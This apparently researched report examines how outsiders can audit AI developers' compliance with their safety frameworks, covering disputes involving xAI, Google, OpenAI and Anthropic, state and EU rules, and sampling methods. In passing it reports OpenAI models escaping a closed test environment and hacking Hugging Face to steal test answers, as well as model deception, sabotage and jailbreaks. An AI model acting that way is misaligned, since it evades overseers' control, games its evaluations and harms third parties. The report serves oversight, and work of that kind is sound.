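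xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* then gives a rate of 0.67% and calls it "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result". For this version, xAI stopped counting answers as lies when the model was obviously playing a role. That is a reasonable correction, since an actor reading a script isn't lying. But it also means that nobody outside xAI can tell how much of the fall from 27% came from a more honest model and how much from the new grading. The vaccination figures of the 1990s had a similar problem, when three large countries changed their data source and worldwide coverage seemed to fall. Even the published results can change, as in xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), where the company corrected its MASK result five days after the card's date.

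### Google's Deep Think update

Anyone could compare xAI's result with its limit, because the company had published both. It is harder to check whether a company ran a test it had promised to run. On 12 February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model reasons for longer before it answers. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its safety framework, Google promises fresh evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

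Gallagher wrote the article for the Midas Project, an advocacy group that tracks AI companies' safety policies. The group asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the evaluations of that model applied. Google had published those three months earlier in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). When the group asked again, Google said it had also run further evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch.

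A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which it describes in the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (Google DeepMind, 2026) as its most advanced model for complex tasks. Swagath (2026) reported in *Google launches Gemini 3.1 Pro AI model across major platforms* that the upgraded Deep Think was the technical foundation for the new model. Gallagher concludes that the public was apparently using an unannounced model for seven days while Google cited tests of the previous model.

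This is plausible but unproven. The jump from 31.1% to 84.6% probably exaggerates how much the underlying model had changed, because it compares a mode that reasons for longer with an ordinary model. The previous version of Deep Think would be a fairer comparison. Gallagher is the only source for Google's two answers, which are somewhat at odds. A company that thinks its old evaluations still apply has less reason to run new ones, although a cautious company might run them anyway.

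If Google did run the tests before launch, it may have kept its promise to evaluate the update but not published the results. It had issued a separate model card for an earlier version, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, according to Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page. Dated records would probably show whether Google ran the tests before launch, but only Google has those records.

### What did OpenAI's framework require?

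In OpenAI's case, the two sides agree on most of the facts but disagree about what the company had promised. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. That level triggers several safeguards, including one against misalignment, which means that the model works against its developers' intentions, for example by deceiving them or sabotaging their research while they use it inside the company.

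In the introduction to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI says it is activating the safeguards associated with High capability. Later, it says it monitors its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and acknowledges that this doesn't prevent harm in the way its formal standard for internal use would require. In a note, OpenAI says it did not have to meet that standard. It had "recently realized" that its framework was ambiguous and could be read as requiring these safeguards for every model with High cybersecurity capability. OpenAI says it meant to require them only if the model also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods.

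The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, and therefore a California law that requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied, saying that indirect tests had found no long-range autonomy and that internal experts had confirmed this (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the relevant documents and did not find them ambiguous. Gallagher reports that two other commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, reached the same conclusion. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

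The critics have the stronger case on the wording. OpenAI concedes that its text can give the impression they describe, and it explained the narrower meaning only when it released a model for which the difference mattered. But it may have intended that meaning from the start, and outsiders can't see the internal drafts that might settle the question.

Even on OpenAI's reading, the answer depends on whether the model had long-range autonomy, and the company wrote that it had no robust test for this. It treated the lack of evidence as sufficient reason to assume that the model lacked such autonomy, although it had cautiously assumed that the model had High cybersecurity capability when it was uncertain about that. The same system card reports that the US government's AI testing centre saw the model make progress on difficult hacking tasks over tens of hours. That doesn't settle whether the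 model was autonomous in OpenAI's sense, but it makes the company's assumption about autonomy look less safe.

The dispute returned in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, had broken out of a closed test environment. The models then hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, pointed out that these models clearly could work alone for long periods and asked where the misalignment safeguards were (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*). The incident involved different models, so it does not show that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability in February.

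Critics also asked whether the models had reached the Critical level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Johnston thought a plain reading of the framework suggested they had, but acknowledged that the definition refers to unknown security flaws "of all severity levels" and that the flaws in this attack might not meet that description. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about the Critical level. It said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish a technical report.

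### Pressure to find nothing

In each of these cases, the company that judged whether a commitment applied also stood to lose from a strict answer. Under Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, finding that a model crossed certain capability thresholds could have forced the company to slow down while its competitors carried on. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the policy, said this created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" (quoted in Gallagher). He does not believe that Anthropic made any unreasonable calls.

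The account's description of pressure to reach convenient conclusions is easier to trust than its claim that the organisation's judgements stayed reasonable. People rarely exaggerate this kind of pressure on their own organisation. The claim about its judgements comes from someone who helped write the policy, and outsiders can't check it. It may well be true, but a series of close calls can each be defensible and still all favour the same outcome.

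Vaccination programmes were under pressure to report more doses, whereas an AI developer with a capability threshold has a reason to report less capability, which is easier to do without lying. Testers who make a weak attempt to bring out a model's abilities will get a low score that looks normal, and they can truthfully write that they found no evidence of danger.

Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that AI companies would discard their safety policies once they became inconvenient. They argued that developers depend on investors and suppliers of computing power, who will not tolerate commitments that reduce profits. Fines are too small to change this incentive much. California's law allows up to $1 million per violation, while OpenAI is valued at $730 billion.

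Still, companies do not always do what is convenient. OpenAI applied costly cybersecurity safeguards to a model that it wasn't sure needed them, and xAI published the 71.9% result that showed it had exceeded its own limit. They may have acted partly out of concern for their reputations and partly because some staff take the commitments seriously.

### Changing a commitment instead of breaking it

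A company can also rewrite a commitment that becomes too burdensome. Anthropic had promised in its policy to pause if a model reached a dangerous level of capability before the required safeguards were ready. In February 2026 it published version 3.0 of the policy, which dropped that promise. According to the Future of Life Institute, the company now promises only to consider a pause, depending on what its competitors do. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *TIME* that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

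This was not a breach, and Gallagher does not claim that the earlier policy required a pause, but it shows a limit of compliance audits. If Anthropic now trained a model that would have triggered a pause under the earlier policy, and did not pause, an auditor who compared its conduct with version 3.0 might find nothing wrong.

Shortly before California's law took effect in January 2026, Anthropic also published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the scaling policy, with levels of risk but no binding safeguards. Anthropic is therefore legally bound only by vague promises, while its detailed ones remain voluntary. Gallagher argues that an auditor would probably find the company in compliance with the framework because Anthropic designed it to be easy to pass.

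That is a critic's view of Anthropic's motives, but whatever the motives were, a law that punishes companies for breaking promises they write themselves gives them a reason to promise less. There is also a case for loose wording. Gallagher cites Dean Ball, who sees the flexibility of California's law as arguably a strength because the technology changes too fast for legislators to settle on the best standards.

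The institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own, and one of its experts blamed Anthropic for undermining safety frameworks "across the board". The panel still gave Anthropic's revised framework the highest grade of the nine, a B-, partly because it provides for outside review.

Some revisions to safety commitments are improvements, and a company that could never correct a badly worded threshold would have good reason not to publish one. But it is hard to tell a correction from a weakening of the commitment, especially when the company does not explain its reasons. An auditor should therefore check each decision against the version in force on that day and report later changes to the text separately, so that a company cannot improve its compliance record just by lowering its standards.

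### Why these cases give no rate of false reporting

xAI's documents show that a developer has released a model that exceeded its own published limit, and Anthropic's revision shows that a central promise can disappear within a few years. Neither shows how common such events are. Watchdogs look for failures, and nobody keeps a list of the releases in which a company did everything it had promised. Even the count of failures depends on who interprets the promises. Between them, the disputes over xAI, Google and GPT-5.3-Codex contain one breach if Google and OpenAI get the benefit of the doubt, and three if they don't.

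The known cases probably also over-represent the more open companies. Critics could catch xAI only because it had published both a limit and a result, and they learned of OpenAI's narrower reading from OpenAI's own system card. Mistral set no threshold, so it has none to exceed. If regulators or journalists ranked companies by the number of known breaches, the companies that disclosed least could appear the most compliant.

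None of these disputes has shown that a developer invented a test result. This is only weak evidence of honesty, because the critics could see only what the companies had published, not the test logs, and could not have detected a plausible fake score.

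## What outside checks do AI developers face now?

As of December 2026, the European Union's AI Office has the clearest legal right to check an AI developer's published claims, because it can demand internal documents and access to models. California and New York rely on what developers report about themselves, and Illinois will not require independent audits until 2028. Most other checks, including tests by government institutes, depend largely on what each developer agrees to.

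| Arrangement | Status in December 2026 | Kind of evidence | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Self-report | Developer |
| New York's RAISE Act | Starts January 2027 | Self-report | Developer |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Audits start in 2028 | Record audit | Developer, which may redact the auditor's report |
| Outside evaluators under the EU code | Voluntary code | Independent measurement | Mostly the evaluator, within confidentiality limits |
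| EU AI Office | Powers since August 2026 | Potentially all three | European Commission, within confidentiality rules |
| Government institutes' tests | By agreement | Independent measurement | Varies |
| Outside reviews of risk reports | By agreement | Self-report, or record audit if the reviewer sees the records | Varies |

### Disclosure in California and New York

California was the first state to pass a law specifically on the safety of the most advanced AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, and to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. It also strengthens protection for employees who report violations, according to the California Legislature's bill analysis, *Artificial intelligence models*.

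New York State's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, works in much the same way. Most of its duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

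Every three months, a large developer must send a state office a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its own models internally. Developers must also report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. Both are self-reports, and the public can't obtain either through a freedom of information request. California and New York require developers to describe how they use outside evaluators, while Illinois goes further and requires an audit, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

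California and New York ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that invented a test result would break the law, but enforcement would depend on someone discovering the fabrication. New York exempts statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. The exemption covers only statements, so a company that honestly misread its own framework, as OpenAI may have done with GPT-5.3-Codex, could still face a penalty for failing to follow it.

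New York also requires a company that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. That would help an auditor establish which promise applied on a given date, but it doesn't stop a company from weakening the promise.

### Illinois's audits from 2028

Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. Much of the law comes from the other two, but Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes its audit requirement as a move beyond self-reported compliance to independent verification. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

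The auditor checks compliance with the law's section on safety frameworks. That section requires the company to follow its own framework, publish a report with each new model, send the state its summaries of internal risks and avoid misleading statements. In the audit report, the auditor must state whether the company has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and the company's reasons for them, and assess its internal controls in detail. The auditor must also explain the audit's methods and the kind of information reviewed.

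The annual audit does not directly cover the duty to report safety incidents, because that duty is in a different section of the law. An auditor would check whether the company has a process for identifying incidents, since the framework must describe one, but the law does not expressly require the auditor to look for incidents the company failed to report. Yet the law would require any federal scheme that replaced it to include audits of incident reporting.

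Auditors can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The company can require them to read the material on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. These limits may be sensible for secret material, but they could make it harder to compare thousands of test records. The law does not expressly give auditors the right to run their own tests on a model. The audit is therefore best classed as a record audit, which may miss a test that company staff ran badly.

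The law doesn't require sampling. It tells auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, which allows either a random sample or a selection based on the auditor's judgement. An auditor could meet the law's requirements by reading policies, interviewing managers and checking a few releases. The report has to describe the auditor's methods, so readers should be able to tell if this is all the auditor did, unless the company redacts that part.

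Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a copy of the report, from which it may remove trade secrets and material that could endanger security or public safety. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can. The state's copy may be redacted too. One provision gives officials access to the report "with redactions", while another protects any unredacted version they hold from public release, so it is unclear when they would receive an unredacted version.

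### The EU code and the AI Office

The EU's code of practice is a voluntary way for developers of general-purpose AI models to meet their obligations under the AI Act. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. The part on the most advanced models, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires each signatory to give the AI Office its full safety framework and a report on each model by the time the model goes on the market. The office may therefore hold a framework from Mistral even though the Future of Life Institute's researchers could not find a published one.

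Signatories must also have qualified outside evaluators test a model for each serious risk, with two exceptions. The first is for a model at least as safe as one that is already on the market or has been through the full assessment. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the old one on relevant tests, apart from negligible or harmless differences. The second is for a company that has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The company must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

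Evaluators must receive adequate access, which can include the model's written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. Access to that version matters because evaluators may underestimate what a model can do if it refuses dangerous requests. The code gives 20 business days as an example of adequate time for most evaluations. The company chooses the evaluators but must explain its choice to the AI Office. It must also give the office any available reports from the evaluators, as far as confidentiality agreements allow, and let the evaluators control the publication of their findings.

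The code has separate rules for outside researchers who test a model after its release. If they follow the company's disclosure procedure, the company can't normally delay publication for more than 30 business days after learning of their findings, and it can't retaliate against them. At least once a year, the company must assess for itself whether it has followed its own framework. It must get an outside security review only if it lacks the expertise to do the review itself.

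The code requires a company to give the AI Office at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. If one output in ten had a serious flaw, five samples would include a flawed one only 41% of the time. The office can ask for more, and 29 would raise the chance to about 95%. But this falls short of a sampling audit because the company draws the samples, and the office has to trust that it drew them at random from all the runs.

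The code could also help settle disputes like the one over Google's Deep Think update. If a deliberate change to a model undermines the company's case that the model's risks are acceptable, the company must finish a new assessment before releasing the change, then give the AI Office an updated report within five business days. Google's update may or may not have triggered this requirement. If it did, the office should have a dated document that would help show whether Google assessed the new version before launch, though the public would not necessarily see it.

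Until 2 August 2026, the AI Office relied on signatories' cooperation. Since then, it has had the power to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and require corrective measures, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Lawfare reports that the office can also commission independent evaluations that include access to source code. The European Commission has adopted detailed rules for conducting these evaluations and selecting the experts. These powers would allow the office to combine an audit of records with its own measurement of a model, which none of the three state laws expressly provides for.

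So far the office has used the milder of these powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. A developer's answer to such a request is still a self-report unless officials check it against other evidence.

Staffing may limit how much the office can check. According to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July. The experts who led the code's drafting expected it to apply to between five and 15 developers, which would give the unit between two and seven people per developer. They had recommended 100 staff for the office's AI safety unit, and pay high enough to compete for technical experts.

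### Tests and reviews by agreement

Outside the EU, government testing has grown mainly out of agreements with developers. In August 2024, the US government's AI safety institute announced that OpenAI and Anthropic would give it access to major new models before and after their release. The institute and its British counterpart published some early results. In other cases, the developer reports their findings. The US government's results for GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, appeared in OpenAI's system card.

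These tests independently measure a model's dangerous capabilities, but they do not show whether the company kept its promises. A model can be dangerous or harmless whether or not its developer followed every rule in its framework.

Private evaluators depend on similar arrangements. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in August 2025. OpenAI let METR see the model's reasoning and answered questions about facts METR could not easily check, such as how OpenAI had trained the model. METR published the results on its own website, but disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had required approval of the text. METR deserves credit for disclosing this condition, but readers can't know whether it affected what METR published.

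Outsiders have also begun to review developers' written arguments about risk. In October 2025, Anthropic published a report on the risk that its models might sabotage people's work. In a separate published review, METR agreed that the risk was very low but disagreed with parts of the reasoning. Such a review can expose a weak argument, but if the reviewer accepts the company's facts, it provides no new evidence that they are true. Anthropic's current safety framework provides for more outside reviews, and their value will depend on how much of the evidence the reviewers can see.

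No developer appears to have published an independent audit of its compliance with its own safety framework in 2026. Companies may have commissioned such audits privately.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ in how much the auditor has to take on trust. An AAL-1 audit relies heavily on information from the company and mainly supports conclusions about a particular AI system. An AAL-2 audit relies less on the company's statements, uses more non-public information and looks at risks across the whole company. At AAL-3, auditors assume even less, and at AAL-4 they can rule out significant deception.

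Suppose a company announces that a model scored below its threshold for dangerous biological knowledge. An AAL-1 auditor might test the version the company provides and accept the company's word that this is the version on sale. An AAL-2 auditor might also read the test logs and interview the testers, but would still have to trust that the company had not withheld other logs. To reach AAL-4, an auditor would need evidence that there were no hidden test runs and no secret, more capable version. Nuclear inspectors face the same problem when they have to confirm that a plant's list of containers is complete.

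Brundage and colleagues call AAL-1 the peak of current practice. In early 2026, most outside assessments used only public information and products. Developers that allowed more access usually did so under individually negotiated contracts whose terms were rarely public. Even a careful evaluator may not be able to check much more independently. METR's assessment of GPT-5, for example, relied partly on OpenAI's answers.

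For technical and organisational reasons, AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. Auditors would need deep access to a company's models, training and computing power, but each additional person with that access could leak or steal something valuable. The proposal suggests using AI tools to analyse or summarise material that is too sensitive for auditors to see. Those tools would need checking too, because auditors who can't see the original material have to trust the tools' output.

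An accurate audit finding may also become misleading within days or weeks, because a company can change a model or the software around it at any time. Brundage and colleagues want findings to expire automatically once the conditions behind them no longer hold, with automated monitoring between full audits. They also call for pilot projects at the leading companies and more trained auditors. For now, they recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for advanced AI generally and AAL-2 as the next goal for the most advanced companies.

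Illinois's audits could approach AAL-2, because auditors will see non-public material and assess the company's controls as a whole. But if they read only what the company shows them, they will still be trusting it to show them everything. A published grade would show that the audit relied on this trust, whereas North Korea's verification factor did not show that counties had been left out of the audit.

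The proposal's many authors include people from organisations that evaluate or certify AI systems, such as METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. They know the practical obstacles well, but some of their employers could gain work if audits became standard, so their view of how much auditing the industry needs calls for some caution. There is less reason to doubt their judgement that the highest levels are out of reach, since an organisation selling audits would gain little from admitting it.

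### Narrower proposals

A compliance review would check only whether a company is following its own safety framework. Homewood, Williams and colleagues explored the idea in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. They argue that such reviews could improve compliance and give people inside and outside the company more confidence. They acknowledge the risks of leaked information, extra cost and damage to the company's reputation. They describe minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive versions, so that companies could start small.

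A review of this kind suits the disputes over xAI, Google and OpenAI better than another test of their models would, because those disputes were about what the companies had promised and done. It would be less useful if a company's framework were weak. This is one reason to prefer the broader audits that Brundage and colleagues propose, in which auditors would also compare a company's practices with regulations and industry best practice.

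The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are large AI developers, treats outside assessments as a complement to a company's internal work, useful where outsiders can confirm a result or supply expertise the company lacks. There is a practical case for this limited role, since few outsiders can test for something like biological weapons risk, and wider access makes secrets harder to protect. But the Forum's members are the companies that would be checked, and this approach lets each of them decide when it needs a check. A company under pressure to release a model may be least inclined to ask for one when a bad result would delay the launch.

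## What could an auditor sample at an AI developer?

An auditor at an AI developer could draw cases from at least six lists: model releases and updates, models in internal use, evaluation runs, safeguard decisions on individual conversations, access to model weights, and incidents. A year's updates may be few enough to check one by one, but nobody could read the millions of daily conversations. The developer holds almost all of these lists, so the auditor also needs a way to find out what is missing from them.

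Developers do not publish most of the counts, so the numbers in the table are rough estimates.

| Unit | Who holds the list | Likely number | Record audit | Independent measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releases and updates | Developer, with partial public lists | Dozens a year, more with small changes | Compare launch dates with test dates | Test the live model |
| Models in internal use | Developer | Unknown | Compare each model's permissions with its approvals | Test the model with the permissions staff give it |
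| Evaluation runs | Developer, sometimes outside testers | Thousands a year | Compare published scores with logs | Rerun a random sample |
| Safeguard decisions | Developer, cloud hosts, app makers | Millions a day | Regrade logged conversations | Send test requests |
| Access to model weights | Developer, sometimes a cloud host | Unknown, mostly automatic | Match each access to an approval | Hire specialists to attempt a theft |
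| Incidents | Developer | Probably dozens a year | Follow each case from report to repair | Search for incidents that outsiders noticed |

### Updates and internal models

Model updates have the best public record, though it is incomplete. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines what nine developers disclose about changes to their models. All nine give models dated or numbered names, but only two publish a central list of which version a general name such as "gpt-5" currently refers to. DeepSeek has replaced the model behind "deepseek-chat" several times since the name became available in May 2024, so an auditor who tested it in two different months might have tested two different models. DeepSeek recorded at least one of these upgrades in its changelog.

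The auditor also has to decide what counts as an update. Developers can change the instructions a model receives before each conversation (the system prompt), the filters that block dangerous requests, or the rules that determine which model handles a request. Relaxing a filter may affect safety more than retraining the model, even if the model's name stays the same. A developer that updates its models 40 times a year might make hundreds of these smaller changes.

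An audit of an update's records should confirm that the company tested the update before launch and released the same version it tested. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) proposes a cryptographic check that the versions match, which in practice could mean comparing digital fingerprints of the two files. At present only an insider could do that, because none of the nine developers published enough for an outsider to confirm that the released model is the one in the safety report.

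There is no public list of the models that developers use internally. Brundage and colleagues say a typical developer's portfolio includes intermediate versions, research models, previews for partners, versions adapted for particular customers, and internal tools with broader permissions than the public product. They call it "portfolio blindness" when an audit finds the best-known product well controlled but misses a riskier system elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI used their Mythos and GPT-6 Astra models internally before releasing them, and that recent high-profile incidents involved models the public could not use. For example, one of the two OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face was unreleased. An auditor who sampled only public releases would miss such models.

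Bodkin and colleagues would also sample the research itself. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, and staff may approve work they don't understand. Under the proposal, an independent auditor selects a piece of work, such as a change to the training method, and questions the people responsible for it, who must answer without help from AI. If they can't explain the work, they must stop developing it until they can. As far as Bodkin and colleagues know, no published assurance scheme for advanced AI requires this.

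### Test runs and conversations

An auditor can draw evaluation runs at random from the logs, compare them with the scores in the system card, and then repeat some of the tests. Brundage and colleagues expect an AAL-2 audit to include these checks, which they think could expose carelessness and cherry-picked results.

The auditor should sample from all the runs, not just the published ones, because scores vary by chance. Suppose a model has an even chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly. It will average about 50%, but the lowest of ten runs will typically be about 42%. A company that wants to stay below a capability threshold could publish only that run, and an auditor who checked only its log would find that it matched the system card.

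OpenAI has shown that a developer can sample conversations on a large scale. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They drew users' messages uniformly at random from the eligible traffic and had a model grade the replies for misbehaviour.

The eligible traffic excluded temporary chats, business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding tool Codex, software that calls the models directly, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The researchers had privacy and technical reasons for at least some of these exclusions, and they state that their estimates best represent the traffic that remained. But someone planning a crime might well prefer a temporary chat, so an auditor could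 not assume that the excluded conversations were equally safe.

Outside evaluators generally can't see private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested a substitute, WildChat, which is a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, shared with users' consent. They took about 100,000 of these, had recent OpenAI models write new final replies, and compared the rate of each kind of misbehaviour in these replies with its rate in OpenAI's real traffic. For three recent models, the predictions were off by a factor of about three on average. For the six kinds of misbehaviour most relevant to agents (models that use tools to carry out longer tasks), the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. WildChat may allow a rough outside check of a chatbot, but it is a poor guide to how an agent behaves.

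### Access logs and incidents

A developer's security systems should record every time a person or program opens the files that hold a model's weights. Most entries are probably routine, since a server has to load the weights to run the model. A simple random sample might therefore contain no human access. The auditor should put human access and any copying of the weights to new locations in a separate stratum, and check whether someone approved each case in advance.

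An auditor can learn little from that check about an intruder who got in without leaving an entry. Specialists can test the defences directly by trying, with the company's permission, to reach the weights. Brundage and colleagues warn that a company may protect its public service well but leave its training and storage systems exposed. They report that at least two leading AI companies have already lost research secrets to theft.

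The incident list is usually short, so an auditor can read all of it and check that the developer made each promised repair. Unreported incidents are a bigger problem. Homewood and colleagues point out that employees may stay silent because they fear retaliation, doubt that anything will change, or expect to profit from a successful launch. They suggest anonymous surveys and private interviews. Krawec proposes a public database of news reports, company announcements, leaks and social media posts about AI, modelled on one that nuclear inspectors use. Building it would not require any developer's consent, and an auditor could compare it with the company's own list.

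### When the list is incomplete

Suppose a company made 50 updates in a year, listed 40 of them, and tested only those 40. An auditor who checks all 40 will report perfect compliance, although one update in five went untested. A larger sample can't help, because the 10 untested updates aren't on the list.

The list an auditor samples from can be incomplete even if nobody is hiding anything. If the list comes from the safety team's testing records, it leaves out any update that skipped testing. Household surveys have the same weakness when their lists are out of date.

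*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes the integrity of a record from its completeness. A digital signature can show that nobody altered an entry, but not that every action was recorded. To find missing entries, the auditor needs a second list, preferably one that somebody else keeps for another purpose, but an agent's actions may leave no record outside its own log. In one of the paper's examples, a mail server's log shows that a message was sent, but the log of the system that grants permissions contains no permission for it, so an auditor would need both logs to find the problem.

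Krawec describes how nuclear inspectors compare a country's declarations with their own inspection findings and with public information, and use each plant's itemised inventory to check whether all the declared material is still there.

An auditor could do something similar with computing power. In a 30-day month, 10,000 chips supply 7.2 million chip-hours. If the training runs, tests and customer traffic on the developer's lists account for 6.3 million and idle time for another 0.4 million, 0.5 million chip-hours are unaccounted for. The developer might have run something it didn't disclose, or it might keep poor records, and Brundage and colleagues regard either as informative. The method suits large training runs, which are hard to hide. It could miss a small retraining run hidden in the reported idle time, and it would miss the relaxing of a filter, which uses almost no computing power.

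An auditor can use billing records to find models missing from a developer's list. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) describes which companies hold which data. For instance, Microsoft hosts a model that Mistral developed, so Microsoft could report how much customers use the model without relying on Mistral. This works less well for ChatGPT, because OpenAI develops the model, hosts it and runs the application.

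Ordinary customers can also detect some unlisted changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a method that tracks shifts in the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words, which some services disclose. It can detect a change as small as a single step of further training. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) aims to make such monitoring cheap for a customer with no special access. A shift that matches nothing on the developer's list is a reason to ask questions but doesn't prove that someone changed the model, since new hardware or software can also alter the probabilities. Customers can't use these methods on models that are only used internally. Abraham and Bucknall also found that six of the nine developers have contract terms restricting benchmarking or competitive use, which could discourage outside testing.

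An auditor can sample from both a developer's system card and its computing records. The auditor can pick 20 results in the system card and look for the logs behind them, to test whether the company really obtained those results. This won't reveal tests that the company ran but never mentioned. To find those, the auditor can pick 20 test jobs from the computing cluster's log and trace what happened to each result, to check whether the company left out the bad ones.

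### Two untested updates out of 40

Suppose the list is complete, and a developer made 40 updates in a year and released two of them without the tests it had promised. If an auditor draws 10 at random, the chance of missing both is (30 ÷ 40) × (29 ÷ 39), or 56%, so the chance of finding at least one is 44%. A sample of 20 raises that chance to 76%, and a sample of 31 raises it to 95%. If only one update went untested, the auditor would need to sample 38 to have a 95% chance of finding it.

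The auditor should therefore check all 40, which gives an exact count for the year instead of an estimate. The basic check is quick because the auditor only compares the dates and versions of the test and the launch.

Repeating the tests takes much longer, so the auditor might repeat them for only eight of the 40, chosen at random, much as nuclear inspectors measure only a few containers accurately. The company should not know in advance which eight.

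### A safeguard that works on 99.9% of requests

Random sampling is much more useful for conversations. Suppose a company promises that a safeguard works on 99.9% of requests. The auditor first has to ask which requests the figure covers. If only one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a safeguard that does nothing gives the right result on 99.9% of all requests, so the promise is meaningful only if it refers to dangerous requests.

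If the auditor checks 2,995 of those requests at random and finds no failures, that supports the claim with 95% confidence. But the test is strict. A safeguard that fails once in 1,000 requests would pass only 5% of the time, and even one that fails once in 10,000 would not pass about a quarter of the time. To estimate a failure rate of around 0.1% to within 0.05 percentage points, the auditor needs about 15,400 requests.

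If one conversation in 10,000 contains a dangerous request, the auditor would have to search about 30 million conversations to find 2,995 of them. A sample drawn from the requests that the safeguard blocked would contain only successes, so the auditor needs a separate way of identifying dangerous requests, along with a random sample of the traffic that looks harmless.

Whoever grades the replies will make some mistakes, and when failures are rare, even a few mistakes can distort the measured failure rate. If the true failure rate is 0.1% and the grader wrongly marks 0.1% of successes as failures, about half of the reported failures will be false. A person should therefore reread every apparent failure.

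Sampling several requests from the same conversation weakens the evidence further. Suppose the auditor takes 10 dangerous requests from each of 300 conversations, and results within a conversation are fairly similar (ρ = 0.5). The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 3,000 requests provide about as much information as 545 independent ones. Finding no failures would then show only that the failure rate is probably below 0.55%, and supporting the original claim would take about 16,500 requests from 1,650 conversations. The auditor can avoid this by taking one request from each conversation.

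But failures may still cluster by user or by method. A jailbreak, a way of wording a request that gets past a safeguard, may work nearly every time once somebody has found it. Suppose users send a million dangerous requests in a year and the safeguard stops 999,000 of them. If the other 1,000 all came from one person with a reliable jailbreak, the company kept its promise, but that person got 1,000 dangerous answers. Specialists who search for jailbreaks are more likely to find this weakness than an auditor who checks a random sample.

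### Where the vaccination comparison fails

Regulators can require an audit of every large AI developer, and auditors can then sample the many cases inside each company. Sampling the developers themselves would be less useful, because only about a dozen have published safety frameworks, whereas vaccination programmes have thousands of clinics. With so few developers, a statement like "70% of developers comply" would mean little, and a random sample could miss the developer that matters most.

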